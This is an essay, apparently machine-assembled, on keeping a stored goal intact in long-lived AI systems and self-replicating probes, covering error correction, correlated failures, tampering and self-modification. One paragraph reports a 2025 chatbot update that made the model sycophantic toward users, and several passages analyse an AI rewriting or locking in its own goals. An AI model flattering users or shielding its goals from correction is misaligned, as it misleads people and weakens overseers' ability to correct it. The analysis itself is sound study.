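# Random corruption, tampering and deliberate self-modification as threats to a stored goal

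## What a stored goal is and the ways it can change

An agent is a person or machine that acts to bring something about, and that something is its goal. Goal preservation is the problem of keeping the goal the same for as long as the agent lasts. The problem is small for a single human, because a lifetime is short. It is larger for an agent that might run for millions or billions of years, or that might copy itself and send the copies across space. Two bodies of writing deal with such agents. One is about the long-term future of artificial intelligence, including whether an institution run by machines could keep to its founders' aims more or less permanently. The other is about self-copying spacecraft, which appear in arguments about why astronomers have found no trace of extraterrestrial civilisations. In both, the agent has to store its goal as information in some physical medium.

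The stored goal is the physical record from which the agent reads its final aims, whether a file, a set of neural weights or a blueprint entry. Goal integrity means that the agent still acts on the goal first stored, with its content and meaning unchanged. An intact record is neither quite necessary nor quite sufficient for this, which causes much of the difficulty in protecting a goal.

### Why the goal has to be written down

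Machines wear out long before a goal of this kind would. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues) puts the typical life of computing hardware at five years. An agent that replaced its hardware that often would use 200,000 sets in a million years, and its aims at the end would be whatever survived all the transfers. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* (Rosenthal, Robertson and colleagues) concludes that because no medium, device or program lasts long enough, an archive must replace all of them over time while keeping the information.

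The need is even clearer in systems that copy themselves. A replicator is a system that builds copies of itself from a stored description, called a blueprint. A replicator and all its descendants form a lineage. John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-replication before his death in 1957. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the four parts of his design: a constructor that builds whatever machine a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints, a controller that runs the two in turn, and a blueprint of all three. The copier duplicates the blueprint as a string of symbols, while the constructor reads it as instructions. Von Neumann also showed that the blueprint can describe an extra machine of any kind, which every offspring will then have too.

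A probe's goal would presumably enter the blueprint as an extra of this kind. A child probe can inherit its ancestor's purpose only through the blueprint. The copier would duplicate a wrong entry as accurately as a right one, and the constructor would build from it, since a machine can follow instructions, as Freitas and Merkle put it, "without knowing what they are being called upon to do".

### Three forms of the record

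The simplest form of stored goal is an explicit file. It might hold ordinary rules or a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the agent can pick the action with the highest expected number. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes a design for self-improving AI agents that uses a signed stack of five layers: an immutable safety constitution, a founding mission, the owner's goal, an improvement objective drawn from the agent's experience, and the current task. Lower layers may narrow higher ones but not override them, and the owner must approve any change to the mission. A program can compare two copies of such a file bit by bit.

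Neural weights, the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network, are as easy to copy as a written goal but much harder to read. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on whether artificial general intelligence would let institutions fix their values for millions of years, observes that humans seem to store their values as a scattered combination of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. AI systems may do the same, in which case no single line in the file is the goal. An engineer can check whether today's weights match yesterday's. But if an agent learns by changing its weights, they will differ for that reason alone, and the engineer will learn very little about the agent's values from the mismatch.

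A third possibility is to keep an entire mind. *AGI and Lock-in* compares this with writing. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma created by new technology, because they did not record enough. A stored mind could answer such a question, whether it was a digital emulation of a human brain or an AI system taught the views of an institution's founders. The institution would start a fresh copy of the mind to act as judge, explain the case, take the verdict and shut the copy down, so that what the judge learned could not accumulate and change its values. The explanation is the weak point, because the judge must learn a lot before judging if the world has changed a lot, and different summaries of the same case might produce different verdicts.

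Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, questions whether a goal is a record at all. He proposes deleting the sentence that states the goal and seeing whether the goal returns. In most current AI systems it would not. A person's honesty would grow back, because perception, habit, memory and relationships all carry it. Goertzel therefore distinguishes between a goal that is merely stored, one that is stable under the agent's deliberate changes to itself, and one the agent possesses, meaning that its ordinary mental processes rebuild the goal after damage. This is a good reason to define goal integrity by what the agent acts on. But the memories and habits that regrow the goal are physical too, and someone can damage or edit them, so Goertzel's case looks more like a very widely spread record than the absence of one.

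### Two questions that sort the changes

Archivists and computer engineers have long lists of what can go wrong. Rosenthal and colleagues name thirteen threats, from decaying media to attack by insiders. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, sorts faults by eight criteria and identifies 31 of the 256 possible combinations as likely. A much shorter list is enough for a stored goal, provided it groups changes by the defence that could work against them.

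Some changes to a stored goal depend on the content of the record, and others don't. A cosmic ray hits a bit regardless of what that bit means, which is why redundancy protects against it. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the chance that random local damage alters the majority of copies falls exponentially with the number of copies. Error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a reader can find and undo a limited number of errors, also rely on damage being independent of content, but need less storage than full copies. Someone who has read the record can defeat both methods by making the same edit in every copy.

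Changes to a stored goal also differ in whether the holder authorised them. Locks, passwords and signatures block writes by people without permission, but they don't stop a holder who has permission from changing the goal.

| | Holder did not authorise it | Holder authorised it |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not depend on the record's content** | Random corruption; correlated failure | Side effect of an approved change |
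| **Depends on the record's content** | Tampering | Deliberate self-modification |

Random corruption and correlated failure share a cell because neither involves anyone's choice about the goal. Random corruption damages copies independently, while in a correlated failure one cause damages many at once, as when a meteor hits a computer and destroys every bit in it. Calculations of how well redundancy protects a goal assume independent failures, so they don't hold for correlated ones. An attacker can also damage many copies at once, but that still counts as tampering because an attacker, unlike a meteor, can adapt to the defence.

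The usual definition of integrity does not cover the cell for side effects. Avizienis and colleagues define integrity as the absence of improper alterations, and in security "improper" means unauthorised. By that standard, a holder who approves a change and accidentally loses the goal has suffered no breach. Goal integrity is stricter, because it fails whenever the agent stops acting on the original goal, even if the change was authorised.

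Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, draws a distinction that divides the authorised column. Koch separates the rules a system runs on, the mechanisms that alter those rules, and the criterion for deciding which alterations to keep. In machine learning, the weights act as rules, the optimiser that adjusts them is a mechanism, and the loss function, the score that training is meant to lower, is a criterion. A change to any of these is blind if the system does not represent what is changing, or even that anything is, and reflexive if the system represents the target or the mechanism and that representation helps cause the change. Whether a change is blind or reflexive does not depend on which of the three it alters, so a system could in principle rewrite its own criterion blindly.

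In these terms, deliberate self-modification of a goal is a reflexive change to the criterion. Koch finds no uncontroversial example of it in current AI. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a partial case, in which the part of an agent that does tasks and the part that makes modifications belong to one editable program, so the agent can rewrite the mechanism by which it modifies itself. The rewritten mechanism may still be subject to a criterion that someone else has set.

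The boundary between blind and reflexive change will not always be sharp. Goertzel doubts that anyone can cleanly separate an intentional change of goal from accidental drift, and this seems right for values held in weights. Strictly speaking, a learning step depends on the content of the record, since it starts from the present weights. But it does not depend on what goal those weights represent, which is the kind of dependence that distinguishes reflexive change from blind change.

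### When no bit changes

Both questions concern changes to the record, but an agent can also lose its goal when the record is unchanged, if it can no longer interpret it. ISO's *Space Data System Practices*, the international standard for long-term archives, defines data as a "reinterpretable representation of information". The Digital Curation Centre gives the example of a printed book, whose characters become information only for a reader who knows the language. Baker and colleagues describe the same problem in archives, where the bits of an old file can remain readable after the last program that could interpret them has gone.

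An agent's goal is expressed in terms of its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its utility function is unchanged, bit for bit, but no longer determines which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

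De Blanc proposes translating the old utility function into the new model. If U gives the utility of states in the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over old states, then applying φ and then U gives utilities in the new model. To find φ, the method searches for translations in both directions that keep the two models' predictions as close as possible. De Blanc tried it on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor it believes to be four squares long, and that then learns there are five. The best of ten runs gave the sensible answer, a utility of 1 for the new right-hand square and 0 for the rest. But the search also settled on several other solutions, and de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large models. If a toy corridor has several candidate translations, a real change in physical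 theory could have a great many, and the original record would not determine which one to use.

The machinery that carries out a stored goal can also fail. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, considers probes that build their successors slightly less precisely each time. If each generation loses 5% of its function and the probes break down when function falls to a tenth, the lineage stops after 45 generations "without a single bit being changed" in its computers. These probes keep their goal but lose the ability to act on it, though similar wear could plausibly affect the parts that interpret the goal. Software can fail in a similar way. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes several weeks of degraded answers from its Claude models in 2025 to infrastructure bugs alone. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal user feedback.

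### Four hard cases

The program that checks a stored goal is part of the record that needs protecting, because random corruption can damage the checker and leave the goal alone. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the checker, the effects may not be random. A faulty checker can pass wrong goals or reject right ones, and if many copies rely on it, one flipped bit becomes a correlated failure. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, since a mutation might set them to consuming the galaxy. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) replies that a simple checksum, a short number computed from the blueprint and compared at each copying, might stop any mutant from working. This assumes that the checksum program is sound. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating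 Probes* (2022) considers damage to that sort of program. The probes' ability to recognise their own kind mutates, and some begin to prey on the others. The paper advises against making a probe stop foraging as a fix for failed self-recognition, because tying the two systems together could let a single mutation break both.

Persuasion, in which a rival who cannot edit the goal talks the agent into editing it, is harder to classify. It resembles tampering because the rival chose the outcome, but the agent weighed the argument, made the decision and used its own write access. It is better to count this as deliberate self-modification, even if the rival lied, because the rival exploited the agent's judgement and the signature on the new goal is genuine, so the defences against tampering never come into play. If the argument only convinces the agent that its goal had always meant something else,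 the record stays the same and the change is a reinterpretation.

The clearest real example of a side effect comes from a software update. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, effects that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as unintended. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. The people in charge had approved the update without approving these effects, so the case fits the pattern even if a chatbot's manner is arguably not a goal. Avizienis and colleagues had already noted that people often recognise faults of this type, deliberate but not malicious, only after the system has behaved unacceptably. The rollback worked because users complained and an earlier version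 still existed. An agent alone between stars might have an earlier version, but it would also need something that still judged by the old standard to recognise the fault.

In the last case, one copy edits a sibling copy. This is self-modification if the goal's holder is the whole lineage, but tampering if each copy is a separate holder. Koch makes the general point that self-modification is relative to a boundary, which the analyst must state and must not change between examples without saying so. Drawing the boundary around the single copy is safer here, because two siblings can hold different goals, each take the other for the corrupted one, and each attempt a repair in good faith. Calling both repairs authorised because they happen within the lineage would hide the conflict. A sibling's edit counts as authorised only if the copy that receives it had already accepted a rule permitting it,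 such as a rule that allows resets to a protected reference copy.

Two questions remain open. The first is which kind of change is most likely to end a goal over long periods, that is, which contributes most to the hazard rate (the chance per unit of time of losing the goal, given that it has survived so far). *AGI and Lock-in* largely dismisses random damage, because once copies are spread widely enough, only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy them all. The second question is whether any mechanism can stop the changes that are not random. According to the same essay, it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but the essay has no argument that excludes every source of drift. People in online forums have disagreed in much the same way about whether the values of the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI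 that wants only to make paperclips, could ever drift.

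## How error correction holds off random damage

*AGI and Lock-in* bases its case for dismissing random damage on digital error correction, which mathematicians and engineers have developed since the late 1940s.

### From repetition to codes

The simplest method is repetition with a majority vote. The agent stores each bit three times and reads the value that at least two copies share. This corrects one flipped copy, but if two flip, the majority is wrong, and a repair program that resets all three to the majority value will overwrite the one correct copy. If each copy has a small, independent probability p of being wrong, the majority is wrong with a probability of about 3p² for three copies and 10p³ for five. When p is one in a thousand, these are about three in a million and one in a hundred million.

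Repetition uses a lot of storage for the protection it gives, and the concept of distance explains why. A code is a list of permitted bit strings, called codewords, and the distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ. The minimum distance of a code, d, is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) gives the standard rule that a code with minimum distance d can detect up to d − 1 errors and correct up to (d − 1)/2, rounded down. If fewer than d/2 positions have changed, the damaged string is still nearer to the original codeword than to any other, so a decoder that picks the nearest codeword picks the right one. Threefold repetition has only two codewords, 000 and 111, which are at distance 3, so it corrects one error. Fivefold repetition has distance 5 and corrects two.

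Richard Hamming showed in 1950 that a code can have distance 3 without tripling the storage. The best-known Hamming code adds three check bits to every four data bits. Each check bit records whether a different set of three data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If any one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one. The code can correct one error in every seven-bit block, using 1.75 times the storage of the data alone.

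Claude Shannon had already proved, in 1948, how far this kind of saving could go. A channel is anything that carries bits from one place or time to another and may damage them on the way, so a memory is a channel from the present to the future. Each channel has a capacity C, which for a memory is the largest share of the stored bits that can be data rather than redundancy. If the memory flips each bit independently with probability p, then

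C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

By the noisy-channel theorem, codes at any rate below the capacity C can make the probability of error as small as anyone likes, provided the blocks of data are long enough. Even if the hardware were so bad that 11% of bits flipped between one repair and the next, the capacity would still be about one half, so slightly more than double the storage would be enough. Repetition, by contrast, can push the error probability towards zero only if more and more copies of every bit are added.

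The theorem assumes that the designer knows how the noise behaves and that the encoder and decoder are faultless. In this simple form, it also assumes that the noise strikes each bit independently. Shannon's proof did not construct the codes, and it took decades to develop practical ones that come close to the limit, such as turbo codes and low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that all these methods also need discrete data. A memory cell that has drifted slightly from 1 towards 0 still reads as 1, and rewriting it removes the drift. A continuous quantity can't be restored this way because it has no nearest permitted value to return to.

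### Repairing before errors meet

Any code can correct only so many errors in a block, and if nobody repairs the block, random damage will eventually exceed that number. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, calculated what happens to a one-bit memory that has a small probability ε of flipping in each cycle. If it starts out right, the probability that it is right after s cycles is

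½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ,

which falls towards one half. At that point reading the memory is no better than tossing a coin. Extra copies don't help in the long run, since a majority vote among coin tosses is another coin toss.

Scrubbing keeps errors from accumulating. On a schedule, a program corrects every block of memory and writes the corrected version back. Gács (1986) points out more generally that information held during a computation decays, so the machine must actively maintain it. A successful scrub resets the error count to zero, so damage matters only if several errors land in the same group before the next scrub. If each bit is stored as three copies, correction fails when two of them flip in that time, and with five copies it fails when three do. Scrubbing more often helps more when the code is stronger. Halving the interval halves the long-run error rate for three copies and quarters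 it for five.

### A petabyte for a billion years

*AGI and Lock-in* refers readers to an online reply in which Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the essay, estimates how much redundancy it would take to keep a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits) for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of any error.

Finnveden started from a failure rate for ordinary working memory of 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ errors per byte per month, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. The figure came from a programmers' forum and is probably pessimistic, since nobody would choose this type of memory for long storage. In the scheme, the computer stores N copies of each bit and once a day resets them all to the majority value. Over a billion years, it would do this 3.65 × 10¹¹ times.

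With a single copy, each bit flips about 5.5 times on average, and only 0.4% of bits never flip. By von Neumann's formula, each bit has a 50.001% chance of being correct at the end.

With three copies of each bit, there are three pairs that could flip on the same day, so the daily chance of losing a group is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 6.8 × 10⁻²². Over a billion years this comes to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per group. A petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ groups, so the expected number of wrong bits is about two million, or one in four billion. A large neural network might well tolerate that error rate, but an encrypted file might not.

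With five copies, three must flip on the same day to cause an error, and there are ten ways to choose those three. The daily chance is 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or about 3.4 × 10⁻³² per group, or 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ over the whole period. The expected number of errors in the petabyte is about 0.0001, so there is a 99.99% chance that every bit survives.

The person who asked the question also correctly observed that any fixed amount of redundancy will fail over a long enough period, because the hazard rate never reaches zero. Over a trillion years, the five-copy scheme would have about 0.1 expected errors. But going from five copies to seven would cut the error rate by a factor of about twenty billion, so an agent can protect its goal for far longer than it could ever need. The daily schedule matters too, though not critically. With a yearly scrub, five copies would give about 13 errors in a billion years.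 Finnveden worried that very frequent resets would interfere with normal use, and that mistakes in the resetting itself might start to outnumber the flips.

Besides bit flips, someone may drop a drive or delete a file while trying to copy it. Finnveden therefore added a second layer by storing the whole encoded petabyte at five separate sites. Suppose that each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its copy on any given day, or about one loss every three years, and that the institution notices and replaces the copy within a day. The probability that all five sites fail on the same day is then 10⁻¹⁵, and the chance that this ever happens in a billion years is about 0.04%. Four sites would be too few, because the chance of a total loss over the same period would be about 31%. Storing five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 petabytes for one petabyte of data.

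No one could check these figures by experiment, because the predicted rate is only one bit error per petabyte every 10¹³ years. The arithmetic is sound, so confidence in the figures depends on the assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that the sites fail independently, and this matters more than the exact flip rate.

### What the redundancy costs

The same person objected that a civilisation that gave 24/25 of its storage to redundancy might lose out to rivals that did not. Finnveden agreed that this would be a big handicap if every bit the civilisation produced or processed needed the same treatment. But only a few crucial files need it, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. If those files made up a thousandth of all data, storing 25 copies of each would add 2.4% to the total. A stored goal is this type of file, so the reply seems sufficient.

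The factor of 25 is also much higher than necessary, because repetition is an inefficient code. One of the BCH codes, which date from around 1960, adds 30 check bits to 993 data bits and corrects any three errors in the resulting block. At Finnveden's flip rate, with daily repair, a petabyte stored in this code would have about 7 × 10⁻⁹ expected uncorrectable blocks in a billion years. This code protects the data better than fivefold repetition does, and it adds 3% to the storage instead of 400%. With five sites, the total would be slightly more than five times the data.

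Redundancy can sometimes save resources, since it lets a designer use cheaper, less reliable parts. *Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design* (2023) builds on earlier results showing that a circuit with threefold redundancy at several levels may in principle need fewer resources than an unprotected circuit doing the same job.

A second version of the objection is that a power with no rivals might accept some risk of losing its goal later in return for, say, ten times as much usable storage now. Finnveden thought this unlikely for most goals. Such a power would have abundant resources anyway, so if its goal could be fully satisfied, it could spare plenty to prevent unlikely disasters. If its goal could always use more resources, most of those resources would still be out in space, and losing the goal early would forfeit nearly all of them. The exceptions are goals that discount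 the future and powers that don't much mind the most likely kinds of drift.

### Correcting with faulty parts

This assumes that the voting itself works correctly, but the circuits that find and fix errors are physical and suffer the same damage as the memory. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* describes the infinite regress that seems to follow, in which each corrector needs another to correct it.

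Von Neumann approached this by analysing a component that takes three inputs and outputs the majority value, and that errs with probability ε. If the three inputs ought to agree, and each is independently wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the inputs are wrong 1% of the time and the voter errs 0.1% of the time, the output is wrong about 0.13% of the time, so even a faulty voter removes most of the error. Repeating the step brings the error rate down to just above the voter's own error rate, ε, as long as ε is less than 1/6. At 1/6 or more, the voter adds errors at least as fast as it removes them, and the output drifts towards being wrong half the time.

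Every scheme of this sort has such a threshold, which depends on the design, and no amount of redundancy helps above it. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) cites Evans and Schulman's general result that components with k inputs cannot compute reliably if their error rate is above (1 − 1/√k)/2, which is about 21% for three inputs. Real hardware has error rates far below this limit. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that normal hardware is so reliable that few systems correct errors in computation at all.

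A circuit also has to compute between votes, which spreads errors. Von Neumann's first design for a complete machine tolerated component error rates of up to 0.73%, but it tripled the number of components for every step in the longest chain of operations. A calculation 160 steps deep would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many components, a factor somewhat larger than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

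The second design, which needed far fewer components, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each computing stage is followed by a restoring stage, which shuffles the wires and combines them in small groups, pushing the bundle back towards having all or none of its wires carry a signal. The wires are shuffled because those that share a history tend to share errors. This design can work if components err less than about 1.07% of the time. For components that fail once in 200 operations, the corrected figures in a modern edition of the lectures put the chance of a malfunction at about 3% for bundles of 1,000 wires, six in a million for 5,000 wires and 10⁻¹⁸ for 20,000. Von Neumann considered bundles of this size impractical with the technology of 1952,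 though perhaps not for nerve cells.

Adding a fixed number of extra wires divides the malfunction rate by a roughly fixed factor, so the redundancy needed for reliability grows slowly with the size of the computation. In a computation of w operations, each operation must fail with a probability well below 1/w, so the redundancy per operation grows in proportion to log w, and the total number of operations in proportion to w log w. Going from 10¹⁵ operations to 10³⁰ only doubles the redundancy each one needs. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) gives the factor more exactly as log(w/δ), where δ is the acceptable chance that the whole computation fails.

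In *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, Pippenger (1986) notes that von Neumann gave only a heuristic argument for this growth rate. Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it, and also found functions for which no design can do better. Pippenger showed that a constant factor is enough for almost all functions.

Krishna and Zémor (2025) proved in *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits* that no family of linear codes (the kind that engineers mostly use) can combine a constant storage overhead, a growing minimum distance and fast circuits for one basic operation on pairs of encoded bits. This is an obstacle to avoiding the logarithm by computing directly on data in an efficient code, without decoding them first. In a code that packs its codewords tightly, it is hard to change one encoded bit without disturbing others. Efficient codes are therefore better suited to protecting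 a stored goal file than to protecting the computation that uses it.

### Why the regress ends

Storage is easier to protect than computation, and it gives the clearest answer to how errors can be corrected when the correcting circuit is itself faulty. *Reliable Memories Built from Unreliable Components Based on Expander Graphs* (Chilappagari and Vasic, 2007) analyses a memory whose cells and correcting circuit both suffer faults. The memory uses an LDPC code, in which each bit belongs to a few parity checks. In every round of repair, each of a bit's checks computes the bit's correct value from the other bits in that check, and the bit is set to the majority result.

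Let x be the share of bits that are wrong just before a round. If the correcting circuit worked perfectly, the round would remove at least a fraction s of the errors, as long as x was below some limit b that depends on the code. Faults in the circuit and new flips in the cells together add at most f. The share of wrong bits before the next round is then at most

(1 − s)x + f.

Suppose a code can tolerate a share b of its bits being wrong, each round of correction removes a fraction s of the errors, and new faults corrupt a share f of the bits per round. If f is less than s × b, the share of wrong bits never passes b, however many rounds go by. For example, if the code can tolerate 1% of its bits being wrong and each round removes half the errors, it can withstand any fault rate below 0.5% of its bits per round indefinitely.

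The corrector doesn't need a second checker, because its mistakes leave wrong bits in the memory, and the next round of correction already works to remove those. The number of gates per bit stays fixed as the memory grows. The result holds even for the worst possible placement of faults, as long as their share stays under the limit. If faults are random and independent, the chance that a round exceeds the limit falls exponentially with the size of the memory.

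*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* gives another version, in which the correctors are actually nested. If each level of voting turns an error rate of ε into cε², for some constant c, then each level squares cε. If cε starts at 0.1, it falls to 10⁻¹⁶ after four levels, so a fifth level would hardly be worth building.

Neither argument guarantees that the final reading of the memory is free of errors. Von Neumann noted that an output on a single wire cannot be more reliable than the last component that produces it. Chilappagari and Vasic therefore count the memory as failed only when even a perfect decoder could no longer recover the original, and *Performance of LDPC Codes Under Faulty Iterative Decoding* (2008) also separates stable storage from error-free reading. An agent can tolerate this limit because misreading its goal might cause one bad decision but would leave the record in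 place for the next reading.

Lasting faults in the corrector are a more serious gap, because the proof about LDPC memories covers only temporary faults. A flipped bit in the corrector's stored program stays flipped and can cause the same mistake in every round. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* cites a 2005 test of this by Sterpone and Violante, on chips whose internal wiring depends on bits in a memory. The circuits had threefold redundancy, yet up to 13% of single radiation-induced flips could get past it by corrupting that memory. The obvious defence is to store the corrector's program in the protected record too and regularly rebuild the corrector from it. According to Chilappagari and Vasic, Taylor proved that reliable storage is possible even with permanent faults, if good components replace the bad ones at regular intervals. A replicator can't assume its replacements are good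 if assembly errors pass from parent to child outside the blueprint.

### What the guarantee covers

Mathematically, a string of bits can last a billion years with a negligible chance of any change if errors are independent, repair continues and nobody writes valid but unwanted data.

Finnveden's two layers leave a combined risk of about 0.05% in a billion years, but this estimate depends mostly on the sites failing independently. A single cause that could destroy all five sites would account for most of the total risk even if it had only a one in a thousand chance of occurring in that time.

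At Finnveden's flip rate, a petabyte with five copies of each bit could go about 420 years without scrubbing before the first error became likely, though with three copies it could go only about 14 months. The hardware would fail long before 420 years had passed, since Baker and colleagues report a typical life of five years. Something must therefore keep supplying power and building replacements, and Finnveden explicitly assumes a functioning civilisation for this.

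A decoder corrects stored data to the nearest codeword and accepts any codeword as valid, so the code cannot detect when one codeword has been replaced with another. Random flips are very unlikely to cause such a replacement, because at least d of them (the code's minimum distance) would have to fall in exactly the right places. But a program with write access can replace the goal with a different, properly encoded goal in one step. Every parity check then passes, and scrubbing preserves the new goal as reliably as it preserved the old one. Detecting the substitution requires something outside the code, such as a cryptographic hash of the original.

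*AGI and Lock-in* states that error correction guarantees that a machine stores data and runs its programs correctly, but does not protect against unpredictable changes that come from correct processing. A program can therefore change a stored goal without being hostile or faulty. For example, an error-correcting code treats every new set of weights that a learning agent saves as valid data.

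## Failures that strike every copy at once

Finnveden's estimate of a 0.04% risk of losing all five sites in a billion years relies on raising each site's daily failure chance of 0.001 to the fifth power. This is valid only if one site's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. The chance that two sites fail on the same day is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails on a day when the first has. If both are on the same flood plain, that second chance might be 0.5 instead of 0.001, and the extra site would add very little protection.

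### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have had a simple way of putting numbers on this since 1974. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2023), in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, trace the method from the nuclear industry to IEC 61508, a safety standard that applies to all industries. The beta-factor model divides a unit's failures into two groups. A fraction β come from causes that disable every unit together, and the rest strike that unit alone. If one unit fails in a given period with probability p, then N units all fail in that period with a probability of about

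βp + [(1 − β)p]ᴺ.

Adding units shrinks the second term very quickly but doesn't change the first, which doesn't contain N. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, estimates that shared causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. If β is 0.1 and p is 0.001, a second unit cuts the chance of total failure from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,900. A third unit lowers that chance by less than 1%.

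If only one in a million failures at Finnveden's sites were shared, a fraction 100,000 times smaller than Jones's typical figure, the probability of a shared failure would be 10⁻⁹ per day. A billion years contains 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so the institution should expect about 365 total losses in that time, and the first would end the goal.

| Share of site failures that hit all five sites | Expected total losses in a billion years | Average wait for the first |
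|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0004 | 2.7 trillion years |
| One in 36 billion | 0.01 | 100 billion years |
| One in a million | 365 | 2.7 million years |
| One in ten | 36 million | 27 years |

To keep the risk below 1%, fewer than one failure in about 36 billion can strike every copy at once. Adding sites would not relax this limit, and making each site more reliable would relax it only in proportion. If each site failed a thousand times less often, the limit would still be one in 36 million.

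Nobody could confirm such a figure by testing. If each site failed once every thousand days, a test fleet of a million sites would need 100,000 years to produce 36 billion failures. Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They found that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent when the required reliability is extremely high, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

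The model tends to be too pessimistic because it treats every shared cause as one that reaches all the units, while a real fire might destroy only two sites out of five. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that its predictions suit systems with one backup but underestimate the reliability of systems with more redundancy. They found 20 versions of the model, and several of the later ones have extra parameters for causes that hit only some of the units. How much extra copies protect a stored goal depends on whether shared causes of failure would reach all of them or only some.

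### How one cause reaches many copies

A physical event destroys every copy within its range, so copies need to be further apart than the reach of the largest plausible event. Even then, they may depend on the same people. The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, and its replica across the river took over as planned. But staff couldn't get to the replica because of the chaos in the streets, and it eventually could not keep running without them. Baker and colleagues use the case to show that putting the copies in separate buildings did not make them independent enough.

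*Correlated Failures* (2021), an essay on digital storage, lists coronal mass ejections as another shared cause of failure. These are eruptions from the Sun that can disrupt electrical equipment across much of the Earth. The Sun's expansion will also become a shared cause over the next few billion years. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that this expansion will end life on Earth, and concludes that an institution could survive by spreading into space.

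Distance slows repair, however. If Finnveden's sites were four light years apart, detecting that one had stopped transmitting and resending its data would take at least eight years instead of a day. A site that fails every three years would be useless in that arrangement. It would make more sense to keep a group of copies at each star to repair everyday damage, and to rely on other stars only if a whole group is destroyed.

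Shared manufacturing defects can defeat redundancy even when the drives fail at different times. At the company Backblaze, one group of more than 1,100 hard drives failed at a rate of 40% per year, and *Correlated Failures* mentions a similar experience at Facebook with a rate above 60%. If someone stored five copies on five ordinary drives, each with a 1% chance of failing in a year, and replaced none of them, the chance of losing all five within the year would be one in ten billion. With drives from the 40% group, it would be about one in a hundred.

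Copies can also fail together when they depend on the same equipment or services. According to *Correlated Failures*, only about half of storage failures begin in the disks or other media. The rest arise between the media and the processor, in equipment that usually handles many drives. Baker and colleagues describe a study of 368 disks at Berkeley in which one power cut caused 22% of all machine restarts over six months. They also point out that losing an encryption key shared by every replica makes them all useless.

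Distance between copies does not protect them from software faults. Identical programs contain identical bugs, so an input that makes one copy fail will make every copy that receives it fail. A false argument that convinces one mind would likewise convince its duplicates.

Repair programs are particularly dangerous because they write to every copy. A bug in Finnveden's daily reset program could put the same wrong value in all copies of a bit before anyone noticed. An attacker who compromised the compiler could plant such a bug in every repair program. One precaution is to repair one site at a time and have someone check the result before repairing the next. This gives ordinary damage more time to build up, but the calculations for random errors leave a wide margin for the delay.

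### Faults that wait to be found

In 2006, Baker and colleagues modeled long-term storage with two copies of the data on separate disks. Their model included correlated faults and latent faults, which nobody notices when they happen. The data are lost if the second copy fails before someone repairs the first, so a fault that stays hidden for years gives the second disk years in which to fail.

One estimate for a commercial disk is based on a visible fault every 1.4 million hours and the assumption that latent faults are five times as common. If nobody checks for latent faults, the expected time to data loss is 32 years, and the chance of loss within 50 years is 79%. Checking the disks three times a year raises the expected time to about 6,100 years and lowers the 50-year risk to 0.8%.

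They then added a factor α, which shortens the expected time to a second fault after the first. Independent faults have an α of 1. With α at 0.1, a value from earlier work on disk arrays, the expected time to data loss falls to 613 years and the 50-year risk rises to 7.8%. They regard 0.1 as conservative, because α could plausibly be as low as two in a million. For instance, a bug in a disk controller's recovery code might cause a second fault almost as soon as the repair of the first began.

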